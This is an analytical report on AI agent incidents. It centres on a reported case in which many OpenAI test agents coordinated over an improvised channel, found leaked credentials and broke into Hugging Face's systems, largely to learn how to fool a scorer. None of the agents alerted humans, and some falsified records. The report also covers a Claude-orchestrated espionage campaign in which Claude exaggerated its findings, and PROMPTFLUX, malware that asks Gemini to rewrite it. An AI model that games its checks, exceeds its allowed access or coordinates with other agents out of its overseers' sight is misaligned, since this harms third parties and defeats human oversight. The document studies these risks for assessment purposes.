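| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
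| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The agents could already produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they had found each answer. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn from its data how to fool this check, which OpenAI did not run.

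The two reports differ on this motive. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. The outside investigators told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the main reason was to learn how the scorer worked. The labels partly support both accounts, but about 60 of the 100 agents were labeled as having the scorer as their primary motive, and about 30 as having solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it.

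Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

The agents did sometimes restrain one another. When one asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. But agents that treat one another as the proper authority may also stop consulting humans.

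### What the group achieved

Wijk and colleagues believe the group of agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For some experiments this is almost logically necessary, because an agent stops running when it submits its work, and only agents that are still running can see what happens next.

The judgement is less certain for the other milestones. Nobody tested a single agent with the group's total budget, so the effects of coordination and computing power are hard to separate, as in many experiments. The group also never found a general way past the scorer during the period studied. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

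In the attack, individual agents made the key discoveries and the group exploited them. After one agent asked on the channel whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials, another found working ones on the internet. The next morning, the agent that had found them also found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose files. Once another agent reproduced this and posted the method, hundreds left other projects to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a server for the first time, and within 13 hours the agents had administrative access to several of the company's systems.

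Without a shared channel, the agent that found the credentials might still have broken in. But it would have been much less likely to search every part of Hugging Face's network at once, and shutting down that one agent might have ended the attack.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. Their first sample had about 80 transcripts and their second about 285, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the agents' activity. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covered just over 90% of the activity on the channel.

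The investigators could not read so much material themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that this may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

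OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it set the scope of their work and could redact anything that was not public. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and how training had produced the behaviour. Forlini adds that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents.

The conditions were also unusual in several ways:

- About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It never intended to release this model.
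- Some agents had budgets far beyond those of OpenAI's public products and ran for days. The more an agent could reason, the more likely it was to use the channel.
- OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, as it does in its other tests of cyber ability.

In preliminary tests after the incident, the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products made its models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is a large improvement for one agent but is less reassuring for a large group. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking out, about ten would be expected to do so. Reducing each agent's chance a hundredfold still leaves a probability of about 10% that at least one breaks out, and if that agent can tell the others how, they could break out too.

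### A danger in itself or a multiplier

OpenAI interprets the incident in two ways in the same report. In its lessons for security, it treats groups of agents as a new kind of attacker that can share discoveries, follow many routes at once and work without human direction. It expects criminals to build such groups deliberately. In its lessons for alignment, it presents the incident mainly as reward hacking, made worse by persistence and impossible tasks, and writes that communication between agents is "not inherently problematic".

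The second reading explains well how the incident began. Tasks that had never been solved made up only 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the channel. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The early training cases that OpenAI describes also began when agents could not get a file they needed. If OpenAI had removed the broken tasks and isolated the agents properly, this attack would probably not have happened.

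Reward hacking is a weaker explanation of what the agents did once they had met. Many shared their work without any clear benefit to themselves, and some risked their own tasks, whereas an agent aiming only for a high score would take other agents' discoveries and keep its own run safe. The agents also gave considerable weight to the group's requests. This behaviour would be dangerous even in agents with solvable tasks if an attacker or one badly behaved agent could post on their channel.

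Training is a likely source of unauthorised communication between agents. OpenAI thinks the habit of working together through its official messaging tool spread to improvised channels. In one training run, the overall rate of such communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. Reducing reward hacking might therefore not stop models from cooperating too readily.

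Outside experts also disagree about what to emphasise. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the safety researcher David Scott Krueger compares the agents to prisoners with their handcuffs removed, which puts much of the blame on the test conditions. But he also compares a swarm to a beehive and suggests it may be better thought of as a single mind. Krueger runs a nonprofit that wants a moratorium on AI development. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, is more confident that people can keep control through rules on access and use.

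Comparing these agents with others that worked on the same impossible tasks but never found the channel could help decide between the readings. OpenAI has presumably kept records of many such agents. Coordination added little if they attacked outside companies nearly as often, and a great deal if they mostly gave up or cheated in minor ways. Neither report includes this comparison. Repeating the test with the same research model would be difficult because OpenAI has deactivated the model and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers.

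The choice between the two readings affects both the rating and the safeguards. If coordination only multiplies other faults, an assessor can count its effects under cyber offence and reward hacking, and a developer can focus on fixing tasks and isolation. If models tend to cooperate against their operators' wishes, assessors also need to test groups of agents that can communicate but have no particular reason to cheat.

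### An espionage campaign with human approval

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers set up groups of agents in which an orchestrator gave separate jobs to subagents, so the coordination was assigned rather than spontaneous. Anthropic, which disclosed the campaign in November 2025, confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

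The attackers pretended to work for legitimate security firms and divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. This is close to the method Jones and colleagues had tested, except that the attackers used copies of one strong model instead of pairing it with a weaker one.

According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take, so the agents' share of the work is a poor measure of who controlled the operation.

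Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic regards this exaggeration as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were reproducing and checking one another's discoveries, which may partly overcome that obstacle.

It is hard to estimate how much risk AI added. Anthropic describes the attackers as professional and well funded, and they mostly used ordinary open-source tools, so they might have broken into some of the same targets without AI. The campaign is stronger evidence that agents let a few people attack many targets at once than that any single break-in required agents.

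### Malware that asks a model to rewrite it

The best-known case of malicious self-modification is much less advanced. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a program the group found in June 2025. It prompts Google's Gemini model for new code that antivirus software will not recognise. One version prompts Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour and to keep the self-rewriting instructions in each new copy.

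Antivirus software often identifies a malicious program by comparing it with known versions. PROMPTFLUX is meant to defeat that comparison by rewriting its own code, a small-scale example of how self-modification can make earlier safety tests out of date. The rewriting changes how the code looks but not what the program can do. The language model it uses stays unchanged on Google's servers, and nothing in Google's description suggests that the program checks whether a new version works better than the last. PROMPTFLUX therefore does not improve itself in the way the amplification argument requires.

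The program was also unfinished. Its developer had disabled the function that would install the new code and had limited the number of requests to Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the program could not yet compromise a device or network, and saw no sign that anyone was using it against victims. Because the program depended on Gemini, Google could interfere with it by disabling the associated accounts and other assets, a weakness that an attacker running an open model would not have.

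Malware has altered its own code for decades, but using a language model to produce the changes is new. Google listed five kinds of malware with new AI features and had seen three in real operations, but it did not describe any of those three as rewriting itself. The Russian state-backed group APT28 used one of the three, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. The malware prompts a language model for commands that collect documents and system information, then runs them without checking them.

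| | Hugging Face incident | Espionage campaign | PROMPTFLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the harmful activity | The agents | State-sponsored attackers | An unknown author |
| Ability involved | Unsanctioned coordination | Coordination set up by the attackers | Self-modification |
| Human role | None in the attack | Choosing targets and approving main steps | Writing and testing the program |
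| Known result | Serious break-in at one company | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | No known victims |

On this evidence, coordination between agents has already contributed to serious break-ins, while self-modifying malware was still a prototype in late 2025. The evidence has little bearing on automated AI research, because malware reports would not cover it.

### Later cases

Attackers' use of AI seems to have grown quickly since then. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had become more productive at research, deception and writing malware in the last months of 2025. By May, the group was describing a shift from early experiments to use on an "industrial scale".

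Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to a news story by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, AI directly carried out or orchestrated most of them, often through several agents. People often supervised the work instead of doing it themselves. The espionage campaign therefore no longer looks like an isolated case, although Anthropic sees only attackers who use Claude and chooses which operations to describe.

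Agents have coordinated without permission in other cases too. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents at other companies. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using keys and code that the earlier agents had left in shared storage, so one group could help the other without both running at the same time.

### What a few reported cases cannot tell

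Incidents can influence ratings even when nobody knows how common they are. Liu and colleagues, for example, cite the espionage campaign as one reason their TrustX rubric is necessary. The campaign is reasonable proof that such attacks happen, but an assessor who cites both a rubric and the famous cases it relies on counts the same evidence twice.

The number of public cases depends on how many incidents companies detect and how many they disclose. Suppose five cases are public. If companies detect half of all cases and disclose half of those, the true number is 5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 20. If they detect only 5% and still disclose half of those, it is 200. The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to suspect that detection is poor, because OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until the victim had published its findings. OpenAI also found many earlier instances of unauthorised communication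 only when it searched old training records.

Even the true number of incidents would not give a rate, because there is no public count of how many groups of agents companies run, how long the groups run or how many have a channel they could misuse. Twenty incidents would be a rate of 2% among 1,000 groups but 0.002% among a million. Reports could increase because agents have become more dangerous, because more people use them or because companies have started to look harder for incidents.

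For estimating frequency, the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident are closer to a single case than to 1,200 independent observations, because they ran mostly on one model, took the same test and read the same messages. Chance also played a part in the incident. Some agents had set up another message board about five hours before the main one, but it never attracted nearly as many agents. Agents seem quite likely to invent such channels, but how large each one becomes may depend on a few early messages.

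Large counts of malicious activity can also mislead. Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. One attack can produce many observations, so this is not the number of attackers or incidents. The catalogue has no entry for an agent that orchestrates an attack by itself, although Anthropic found that the use of such agents distinguished the most dangerous attackers. Analysts who rely on the catalogue can therefore count password theft much more easily than coordinated agents.

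Developers could supply better evidence by also reporting the runs in which nothing went wrong. If a company monitored 300 independent and comparable groups of agents and found no unsanctioned coordination, it could be 95% confident that the rate under those conditions was below about 1%, provided its monitoring would have detected any coordination that occurred.
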